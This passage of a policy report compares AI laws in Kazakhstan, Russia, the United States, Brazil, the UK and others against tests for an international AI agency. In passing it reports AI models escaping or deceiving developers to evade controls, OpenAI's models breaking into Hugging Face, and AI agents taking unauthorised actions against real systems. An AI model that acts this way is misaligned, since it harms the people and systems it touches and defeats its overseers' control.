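Much of the rest of the law is industrial policy. It sets up a development fund and gives companies vouchers for computing power and preferential treatment in tax and public procurement. The prime minister can also require important AI applications in essential sectors to run on national AI infrastructure. The stated purpose is to keep them secure and under control, but the requirement would also guarantee customers for domestic data centres.

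### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's law, in force since 18 January 2026, is shorter than Vietnam's but requires more preventive work from developers. Unicase's *Kazakhstan’s First Artificial Intelligence Law to Take Effect on 18 January 2026* summarises the law's 31 articles. Developers and owners of AI systems must identify foreseeable risks from normal use and predictable misuse, and take steps to reduce them. They must review their risk assessment at least once a year and shut a system down if it threatens people's rights or interests.

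The labelling rule is also broader than Vietnam's, which does not require machine-readable marks in text. Text, images, audio and video that AI has created or altered must carry both a machine-readable mark and a clear notice to users. People can ask how a system works and what data its decisions rest on, and they can refuse to deal with AI unless the law requires it.

Kazakhstan's list of banned practices resembles the EU's and includes covert manipulation, social scoring, emotion recognition without explicit consent, and sorting people by biometric data, politics or religion. But Comparitech's *AI legislation*, an early 2026 comparison of 178 countries, mentions reports that the authorities use facial recognition to monitor activists. Inspectors who judged Kazakhstan by results would want to know whether the ban on profiling restrains the police as well as companies.

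Kazakhstan passes the developer test because its risk duty covers AI systems in general, including a chatbot built on a frontier model. On paper, this duty is much wider than South Korea's duty to manage risk, which applies only above 10^26 operations, but it is also vaguer. Comparitech finds the law less detailed than the EU AI Act and more open to interpretation. A developer might satisfy the duty with a short document and no tests. It is unclear how far the law binds a foreign company that supplies only the underlying model to a Kazakh business.

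Kazakhstan's Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development, created in September 2025, leads on AI. A companion law set penalties by adding breaches of the AI rules to the code of administrative offences. The fines appear to be small, at most a few thousand dollars even for a large company that offends repeatedly, but they pass the binding-duty test because it sets no minimum. The ministry rates only partial on authority because it is unclear whether it can make a developer change a model.

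The law also provides for a national AI platform that will offer companies data, computing power and tools for training models. As in Vietnam, the government wants to use one statute to regulate AI and build an AI industry. In Kazakhstan, though, the safety duties are substantial enough to matter if the ministry enforces them.

### Russia's sovereign and national models

Russia's State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the law on 8 July 2026. The president then signed it, and the government published it on 26 July (Interfax, *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies*, 2026). Most of it took effect on 1 September.

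The first draft covered the whole AI market and divided liability for harm among the companies involved. By the time the Duma voted, the bill had no liability rules and covered only "large foundation models", according to the law firm Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026). These are models that can do many kinds of tasks, serve as a basis for other software, and have at least a billion parameters.

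Russia's threshold of one billion parameters is very low. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A one-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^21 operations, less than a thousandth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Russia's threshold defines which models the law covers and does not single out dangerous ones.

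The law centres on two labels, "sovereign" and "national", which developers can seek for their models. For either label, Russian citizens or public bodies must control the developer, and the model must run and store its data in Russian-owned data centres in Russia. The model must also comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", under a procedure that the government has not yet set.

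A sovereign model must be Russian at every stage, and its developer must be able to repeat the whole development process, including training. A national model may use open-source components, including foreign ones. Almost all of Russia's major AI systems are based on foreign models, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). Without the national category, few Russian developers would qualify.

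Developers of models with either label can get state support and access to state data for training. The government may also require sensitive systems, such as its own information systems, to use only labelled models. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said the aim was to "give Russian AI its own color" and encourage its use in critical fields.

The safety duties are separate and much smaller. Developers of sovereign and national models must take security measures, set operating rules, and keep enough technical documentation for someone to assess whether the model is safe to use, but no one has to carry out that assessment. A developer that does not want a label has none of these duties, however capable its model is.

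The rules on the two labels, developers' duties, content labelling and the use of copyrighted works in training take effect on 1 March 2027. Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026) reports that existing systems are exempt until September 2032 if their data stays in Russia.

Xinhua also reports that AI-generated audio and video must carry a label. Pepeliaev Group and Interfax instead describe labelling as a right of users, and Pepeliaev Group explains that large online platforms must make labelling possible. Their account is more convincing because Pepeliaev Group details the conditions for platforms and Interfax wrote after the president had signed the law.

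Russia passes the statute test but fails the other four. Developers face no known penalty for breaching their duties under the law, which divides powers among the president, the government, ministries and the central bank without clearly giving any of them the power to inspect a developer and order changes. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the text as a framework that acts primarily as an incentive to developers.

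### Peru, El Salvador, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan

Comparitech counted 33 countries with comprehensive AI legislation in early 2026, 27 of them in the EU. The count does not reliably show which states pass the statute test, because it includes China, which has no national AI act, and predates Russia's law. Comparitech also found 47 countries working on AI legislation at the time, so a small state may have passed a law since then with little notice, though a law that only funds AI would not count.

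- **Peru** passed a short law promoting AI in July 2023, about a year before the EU AI Act entered into force. A regulation issued in September 2025 bans some uses and sets duties for high-risk ones, which it phases in by sector over several years. The government's digital secretariat leads on AI, but the rules appear to contain no fines of their own.
- **El Salvador** passed a law in early 2025 that promotes AI and creates a National Artificial Intelligence Agency. Comparitech notes that it lists no unacceptable practices, and cites the legislator Claudia Ortiz, who pointed out that only one provision concerns the ethical use of AI. It is unclear whether the agency has issued the technical security criteria expected of it.
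- **Uzbekistan** has no separate AI act. In early 2026 it amended existing laws, mainly to require labels on AI-generated content and to punish the misuse of personal data with AI. These rules fall largely on people who use AI or publish its output, and no dedicated AI regulator is known.
- **Kyrgyzstan** put a chapter on AI into its Digital Code, which the president signed in summer 2025 and which took effect in early 2026. The chapter sets principles and asks for more care with systems that could do serious harm. It is not clear which body can enforce it against a developer, or with what penalties.

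Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan fail the statute test because they put their AI rules into laws on wider subjects. This is harsh on Kyrgyzstan, whose AI chapter may require more of AI companies than El Salvador's entire act. But China's article on AI in its Cybersecurity Law did not count either, and the same test has to apply to every state.

### Why a state without a frontier developer can legislate early

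Peru had an AI statute before the EU did, while the United States, home to most frontier developers, still has no general federal one. The decision is easier for a country with no such companies, because no large domestic developer will lobby against the bill or threaten to move abroad, and a rule on the largest models costs local businesses little. Legislators can also borrow from existing laws elsewhere. Baker McKenzie calls Vietnam's risk classes a clear example of the "Brussels effect", in which other countries copy EU rules.

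The same absence makes the law harder to enforce. If Kazakhstan ordered an American developer to redo its risk assessment, the developer could stop serving Kazakhstan and lose very little revenue. Leaving the European market would be much harder. The IAIO plan could help small states enforce their laws, because a company that defied one certified regulator might have to answer to all of them. That is a good reason for an agency to admit such states even if they have never supervised a frontier model.

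An agency that required only an AI statute, whatever its purpose, would admit Russia and El Salvador on the basis of laws written mainly to build an industry. It would also give some international standing to Russia's approval procedure, which checks a model's values and its owner's nationality but may never check whether the model can help build a weapon.

A single law can both promote and regulate AI, as South Korea's does. The agency should therefore ignore a law's title and preamble and judge it by what a developer that wanted no subsidy would have to do differently. In Kazakhstan, such a developer would have to assess risks every year; in Vietnam, it would have to classify its systems and report serious incidents; and in Russia, it would have to do almost nothing.

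### How the seven states score

| State | Statute | Binding duty | Developer | Authority | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Pass | Partial: fines await a decree | Pass: incident reports | Pass | Fail |
| Kazakhstan | Pass | Pass | Pass: risk assessment | Partial: power to order changes unclear | Fail |
| Russia | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Peru | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
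| El Salvador | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Uzbekistan | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Kyrgyzstan | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The scores for the last four states are provisional. A penalty or enforcement power counts as absent unless there is clear evidence of it, so an agency should check the official gazettes before rejecting any of these states. Peru's score is the most likely to improve, because its duties for high-risk uses are still being phased in. Kazakhstan's pass on binding duties depends on the companion law, which the agency should also check in the official gazette.

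Vietnam's partial rating could be too strict, since the ministry can already suspend a system. But in China, which passes the same test, officials can already impose fines.

Russia comes closest to having a trade restriction, since its government can exclude foreign models from sensitive systems. But it would exclude them based on who controls the developer and where the data is stored. Russia fails the trade test because it would exclude an American model even if the agency had fully approved the United States.

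## The United States and its state-level AI laws

The United States has no general federal AI law, although American companies build most of the leading models. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier developers, and California's has been in force since 1 January 2026. An agency with a national AI law requirement would therefore have to decide whether laws in three states can meet it for the whole country.

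### What Congress has passed and what it is considering

Two federal statutes come close to passing the statute test. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 coordinates and funds federal AI research. It is specifically about AI, but it gives tasks only to federal agencies, and a law that only funds AI does not count. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. It applies whether or not the images were made with AI, so it is not specifically about AI.

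Members of Congress have introduced dozens of other AI bills, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Even narrow bills move slowly. One that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue passed the Senate in January 2026 but had advanced no further by June, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Three proposals would regulate frontier developers directly.

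| Proposal | Stage | Main duties | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits every six months | Blocks laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House, July 2026 | Risk assessments, audits and incident reports, scaled to the developer's size | Sets uniform national standards |
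| Senate draft | Under negotiation in September 2026 | Duty to design against catastrophic risks; government can block a release | Overrides state AI laws |

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the Great American AI Act. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, considers it the best federal attempt so far but opposes passing it unchanged. The group thinks the draft overrides too much state law and gives federal officials somewhat too little power. Obernolte then sponsored the FRONTIER Act, and Trahan was one of its five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

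The Senate draft could go furthest. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and that companies could challenge such decisions in federal court. This power would resemble the IAIO's frontier-model licence, except that it would apply at release instead of before training. As of September, the senators had not published a text and were still arguing over who should run the safety tests.

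Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced in the new Congress. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to remain but thinks a federal standard could follow. Members of both parties already support a federal standard in principle, but they would still have to agree on how much state law to override, and the president could veto the bill.

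### Executive orders and voluntary testing

The White House has dealt with frontier models through executive orders, which direct federal agencies and cannot by themselves put new duties on private companies. Its order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens by crediting American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to overregulate.

The order then sets up a testing scheme in which federal agencies develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together. Developers can decline to take part, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, according to Taft's *President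 Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The administration has since finalised the scheme, an official told CBS News.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, also tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It may well have better technical knowledge than many regulators with legal powers, but it cannot make a company hand over a model or delay a release. The Great American AI Act would give CAISI a basis in statute (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026) and require developers to report serious incidents to it.

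On 29 September the president signed another order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), and the administration announced an accord with the industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Neither an order nor an accord is a law adopted by the legislature, so neither helps the United States meet the statute test.

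### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, the same training compute threshold that South Korea uses. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

The law is about catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. For example, the model might help someone make a biological weapon, might carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or might escape its developer's control.

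A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it will do then, how it protects the model against theft, and who inside the company is responsible. The developer reviews the framework at least once a year and publishes any important change within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it also publishes a report with a summary of its risk assessment.

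Each company writes its own framework, so two developers can promise very different things. But a company must follow the framework it publishes, and California can fine it if it doesn't. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without the safeguards its framework required. OpenAI denied this and argued that the group had misread the framework. The dispute illustrates a weakness of the law, which is that a company can make its framework harder to violate by wording it vaguely.

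SB 53 is stronger on models that a company uses only internally. The framework must cover internal use, and large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks this use might create. The Chinese, South Korean and EU rules largely don't cover internal use.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the state laws generally cover only incidents that cause actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, or in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. Research cited by Schwab and colleagues found no duty to report near misses, and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report.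 Nobody was physically hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI might not have had to report the break-in in California unless the models had also deceived it.

Companies may not punish employees who report catastrophic risks or breaches of the law. They must tell the employees covered by this protection about their rights, and large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These rules matter because the state depends heavily on what companies disclose, and an employee may be the only person able to contradict a company's account.

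The attorney general enforces the developers' duties by suing for fines of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover, which would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter bill than California's SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban, cut the fines and brought most of the text into line with SB 53. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

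Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315. It is the first of the three laws to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the audits and safety frameworks become compulsory a year after the rest of the law takes effect.

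| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Outside audits | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

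All three laws use a threshold of 10^26 operations. New York and Illinois also require large developers to keep information about their ownership on file with the state. New York officials can write more detailed rules under their state's act, and only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

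### Attempts to override the state laws

Congress can override state laws on interstate commerce because the Constitution makes federal law supreme. Its broadest attempt to do so for AI was a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99–1 in July 2025.

In December 2025 the president issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The department later joined a lawsuit by the developer xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the department has to persuade a judge.

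One argument named in the order is that such laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. That argument has been harder to win since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork came from other states. A developer that sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act could also argue that requiring it to publish a safety framework violates its freedom of speech. The result of that argument is harder to predict because the pork case did not involve free speech.

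In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to act on a legislative framework under which states should not regulate AI development, because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. States would keep general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

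The Great American AI Act would override less state law than the 2025 ban. For three years, states would be unable to enforce laws that specifically regulate the development of an AI model, but they could still regulate how companies offer and use AI. The line between the two is hard to draw. For instance, a law on chatbots for children may concern use, but if it requires a company to train the model differently, it may also concern development. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the three frontier laws to be the most affected.

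The effect on the country's scores would depend on what replaced those laws. The 2025 ban contained no duties for frontier AI, so it would have left the United States with almost no frontier rules to show an agency. The Great American AI Act would replace the state rules with similar federal ones. One safety group complained that the act would do too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The act would still bring the United States much closer to meeting a national AI law requirement.

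### Federal powers that already apply to AI companies

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries, including AI. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported.

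The FTC can also make a company change its practices. In 2023 it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. It can usually fine a company only after the company breaks an earlier order or a specific rule, but these fines can exceed $50,000 per violation.

These powers work best when a company has made a promise. If a developer advertised that it tested every model for hacking ability but didn't do so, the FTC would have a good case for deception. If the developer had made no such promise and its model hadn't yet harmed consumers, the FTC would probably struggle to make it run the test.

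The Commerce Department has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a broader rule that sorted countries into three tiers for access to chips and to the most capable models. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before most of its requirements applied. Even that rule would have failed the trade test, because the US government assigned the tiers itself.

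### Can three state laws qualify the whole country?

The best argument for counting the state laws is that they already cover the companies an agency would care about most. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with the most advanced models, and all three have their headquarters in California. SB 53 would probably still apply to them if they moved, because it does not depend on where a company has its headquarters. Developers also have little reason to build a safer model for California and a riskier one for other states.

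The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws a "de facto national compliance standard", and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes them as essentially a national framework. Both firms advise companies that have to comply, so their descriptions are useful evidence of how developers are likely to behave, but they don't mean that the national government has promised anything.

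The Constitution bars states from making treaties and lets the president make them with the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. The federal government could join an agency and cite California's SB 53, but it could not guarantee that California would keep the law. Congress can override a state law, but it cannot order a state to pass one or make state officials enforce a federal one.

If an international AI agency found fault with California's enforcement, its finding might not bind the state without an act of Congress. This happened with a 2004 ruling by the International Court of Justice, which required the United States to review the convictions of a group of Mexican prisoners, including José Medellín, who was on death row in Texas. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that the ruling did not bind Texas without an act of Congress, and Texas executed Medellín that year.

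California could try to deal with the agency directly. In 2014 it linked its carbon market to Quebec's. The Trump administration sued over the link, but a federal trial court upheld it in 2020. State insurance regulators, which supervise most insurers in the United States, also take part in the International Association of Insurance Supervisors. The agency could assess California's AI regulator and publish the result, as it might for Taiwan's, without making California a member.

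This would work less well if certification affected trade. The Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, and in 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies for doing business with Burma, because it interfered with federal sanctions. A California ban on AI imports from uncertified countries would probably fail for similar reasons.

On balance, an agency should count the state laws as evidence that American frontier developers have legal duties, but not as a substitute for a federal commitment, because Congress could override them with a single law and the current president wants it to. If the agency did certify the United States on this basis, the certification should lapse automatically if Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them. A short federal statute making the state duties a national minimum would be a better solution,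 and it would not require Congress to design a new system.

### The US position on global governance

The current administration has shown little interest in joining such an agency. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the head of the US delegation said the country "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to a news agency report in Dawn. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had taken the same position at the UN Security Council in September 2025.

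The United States nevertheless signed the New Delhi declaration, in which 91 countries and organisations called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. AI safety campaigners thought the text too generic to protect anyone. The United States could sign it and still reject global governance, because the declaration set up no body that could inspect or certify a country.

The June order shows that the administration became more willing to test frontier models at home, but a voluntary national scheme does not reverse what the US delegation said in New Delhi. Smith thinks the new Congress could bring closer ties with Europe. But Congress cannot make the president negotiate a treaty, so it has more control over whether the United States has an AI law than over whether the country joins the agency.

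### How the United States scores

| Test | Federal law only | Federal and state laws | Reason for the second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Fail | Partial | State laws cover only part of the country |
| Binding duty | Fail | Partial | Duties with fines, in force in California |
| Developer | Fail | Partial | Risk assessment and incident reports, in force in California |
| Authority | Fail | Partial | California receives reports but has no clear power to order changes |
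| Trade | Fail | Fail | No restriction depends on an international agency's approval |

The second set of scores is fairer to compare with other countries' scores, because China's local regulations counted towards its statute score. The New York and Illinois laws will not change the result when they take effect in January, since the three states together are still only part of the country.

An agency could reasonably raise two of the federal scores. If it accepted any statute about AI, including one on government research, the 2020 act would pass. If it counted general consumer law, the FTC's powers would earn at least a partial score on authority, but Japan received no credit for its general laws.

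SB 53 already applies to the three leading American developers, so an agency concerned only with those companies could treat the partial rating on the developer test as a pass for as long as the law remains in force.

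## Brazil, the United Kingdom and other countries with bills or policies

Brazil's Senate passed a general AI law on 10 December 2024, but it is still a bill two years later. The United Kingdom runs a highly respected AI testing body, but no statute gives it power over AI companies. Canada's AI bill lapsed, and India has chosen guidelines over a law. None of the four countries meets the statute requirement, and unlike the United States, they have no state or provincial laws on frontier developers to rely on instead.

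Few jurisdictions have legislated, and most of the others are in this position. Schwab and colleagues mapped 20 jurisdictions, including every country discussed below, and found that only 22% of the provisions relevant to general-purpose AI were in binding law.

### Brazil's Bill 2338/2023

The bill went from the Senate to the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025 and has remained there since. On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said that deputies were still drafting the text and had to talk to the Senate before it could move forward (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The deputy in charge of the draft, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished his report (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*). By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections (Startupi, 2026, *Congresso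 adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*). No vote is known to have taken place since.

Ribeiro still has to present a report, and the Chamber has to approve a text. If deputies change the Senate's version, it returns to the Senate, which can accept the changes or restore its own wording. This is why Motta wanted an agreement first. Once Congress passes the bill, the president can sign it or veto all or part of it. A new Congress takes office in February 2027. The Chamber normally shelves unfinished bills at the end of a term, but not those that began in the Senate, so this one should survive, though its supporters may have to negotiate again with new people.

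The Senate's version sorts AI by risk. It bans uses of "excessive risk", such as social scoring by public authorities and systems designed to produce child sexual abuse material. High-risk uses, including hiring, school admissions, medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, require an assessment of their effects on people's rights. The bill sets lighter requirements for other systems. The national data protection authority would coordinate enforcement, while regulators in fields such as health and finance would keep their powers. Fines could reach 50 million reais (roughly $9 million) per violation, and the authority could suspend a system.

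Brazil would pass the developer test if this version became law. Before releasing a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk, developers would have to test it and document how they had identified and managed foreseeable risks. Companies would also have to report serious incidents. In the sample that Schwab and colleagues mapped, this could be the first binding duty outside the EU to test models.

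Most of the Senate's version of Brazil's bill would take effect two years after publication, although some parts would start sooner. If the president signed the bill in early 2027, most of Brazil's "fail" ratings would first change to "partial", and some might not change to "pass" until 2029.

Whether Brazil needs this law is open to question, because developers already have to test their models for the EU. Schwab and colleagues report a debate about whether the EU's rules also protect people elsewhere. One side argues that a developer can train a single model for the whole world and prepare the full safety paperwork only for Europe, because the paperwork costs little compared with the model. The other side replies that the EU's safety measures for the largest models apply to the model itself, which benefits everyone who uses it. Both may be right, in which case Brazilians would get the safer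 model, but without a national law their regulator would have no right to see the test results or to be told about an accident in São Paulo.

Two narrower initiatives don't change Brazil's current scores. The electoral court has imposed strict AI rules on the 2026 campaigns, but, like the Japanese labelling rule due in 2027, these govern election material. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reported that a committee of the Chamber approved a bill in June on the rights of consumers who use AI. It would require audits for discrimination and let people request human review of automated decisions, but it is also still a bill.

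### The United Kingdom's existing regulators

British government policy is for existing regulators to deal with most AI systems "at the point of use", according to a minister's written answer to the House of Lords in September 2026 (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The medicines regulator, for example, looks at AI that diagnoses patients, and the data protection regulator looks at hiring software that misuses personal information. If both products run on the same general-purpose model, neither regulator is responsible for the model.

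The Online Safety Act comes closest to filling this gap. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can demand information from online services and fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover, and it considers that the Act covers some chatbots. But the Act is a general law on online services, and Japan got no points for general laws. Ministers promised in February 2026 to bring all AI chatbots under the Act's rules on illegal content. If an extension that names chatbots is now in force, the UK should get a partial score on the binding-duty test.

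Around the start of 2025, the UK government agreed with a parliamentary committee that AI-specific legislation was necessary and said it would "shortly" consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* also records a promise to put the government's AI safety institute on a statutory footing. Neither the consultation nor the statute is known to have followed.

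### Parliament's calls for a bill

Pressure for a bill grew after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Ten days later, on 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), objects that developers can pass liability to the businesses that use their systems, even though those businesses are often less able to find the risks. The report's 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for developers and a ban on AI that infers people's emotions, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026).

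A second report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), concentrates on frontier AI. Published on 18 November, it finds that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and lists ten gaps. Some of these closely match the tests used here. The government has no statutory power to gain access to a model or stop its release (the authority test), and developers don't have to provide safety evidence before release or report incidents (the developer test). The committee recommends a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, along with narrower laws and an international convention.

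UK ministers have not ruled out a law. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to the committee in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". But the government's reply to the human rights committee, published on 20 November, stressed the role of existing regulators. Ten days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that common international principles should come before further national legislation, and the government has set no timetable for an AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham hopes the G20 countries will agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in November 2027.

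The UK government intends to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would cover data centres and require organisations to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The bill would not help the UK on the developer test, because the duty to report would fall on the organisation attacked. If an AI agent broke into a British hospital, the hospital would have to report it, but the agent's developer would not. Burnham accepted that the bill does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI.

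### What the AI Security Institute can do

The UK government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. AISI tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and looks for ways around their safeguards. In a Commons debate in May 2026, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister called it one of the only laboratories in the world to have worked with all the frontier companies before they released their models. Anthropic's Mythos was one of those models.

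The institute also disclosed in July that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people in 19 events across ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. In a letter to Burnham on 29 November, it warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) quotes the institute's conclusion that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though the institute remained "highly uncertain" about this.

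The institute can do all this only if the companies cooperate. It is not a regulator, and no law lets it demand a model, require an incident report or delay a release.

### Should technical capacity count without a statute?

The UK has a reasonable complaint about the developer test. It fails even though its officials run the models and record what they do, while South Korea passes because it requires developers to assess their models' risks, which they could do largely on paper. An agency that wanted to know whether a new model could attack a power grid would learn more from the UK's AISI than from a developer's filing in South Korea. Expertise in running such evaluations is also scarce, and the EU's own evaluation unit is small.

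The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action if public and company assessments differ. Voluntary cooperation also doesn't guarantee early access to new models. Suppose AISI found that an unreleased model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and the developer thought its safeguards were good enough. AISI could warn the company and the prime minister, but the developer could still release the model. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, could restrict the model's access to the European market.

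Companies can also influence what outsiders learn. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Anthropic may have had good security reasons, but an evaluator that works by invitation cannot easily contest redactions, and a foreign government relying on its report would not know what was missing.

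Counting technical capacity would also make the requirement almost meaningless. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every government evaluation body in their sample lacked the power to act on its findings. If AISI were enough, Japan, Canada, India and Singapore could cite their own safety institutes, and the United States could cite CAISI. Other members would then accept trade restrictions or costly inspections in return for arrangements that a developer could end by declining to take part next time.

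A better argument against a statute is that it might damage the institute. Companies may share models with AISI because it cannot punish them, and its researchers may not want to enforce rules. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. The committee also wants to protect the voluntary cooperation. But Parliament could give a different body the power to issue orders and leave the testing to AISI. Many countries divide aviation safety in much the same way, with accident investigators finding out what went wrong and a separate authority grounding the aircraft.

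Technical capacity should therefore not replace a statute, and the UK's capacity does not count toward the requirement. Once a statute exists, capacity should matter a great deal, because a regulator needs it to use its powers well. Meanwhile, an agency could use AISI without admitting the UK as a member. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, many of which have laws but few people who can test a frontier model.

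A short act would be enough for the UK to pass every test except trade if it required frontier developers to give AISI access before release and to report serious incidents, set fines for breaking these rules, and let a named regulator order changes. It would have more effect than a similar act in most countries because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

### Canada's lapsed bill

Canada came closer to passing an AI law than the UK has. In June 2022 the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the country's privacy law. Companies responsible for "high-impact" AI would have had to assess and reduce its risks, keep records, and tell the minister if a system caused or was likely to cause serious harm. The maximum fine would have been C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher. That is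 a larger share of revenue than the EU can fine a model developer today.

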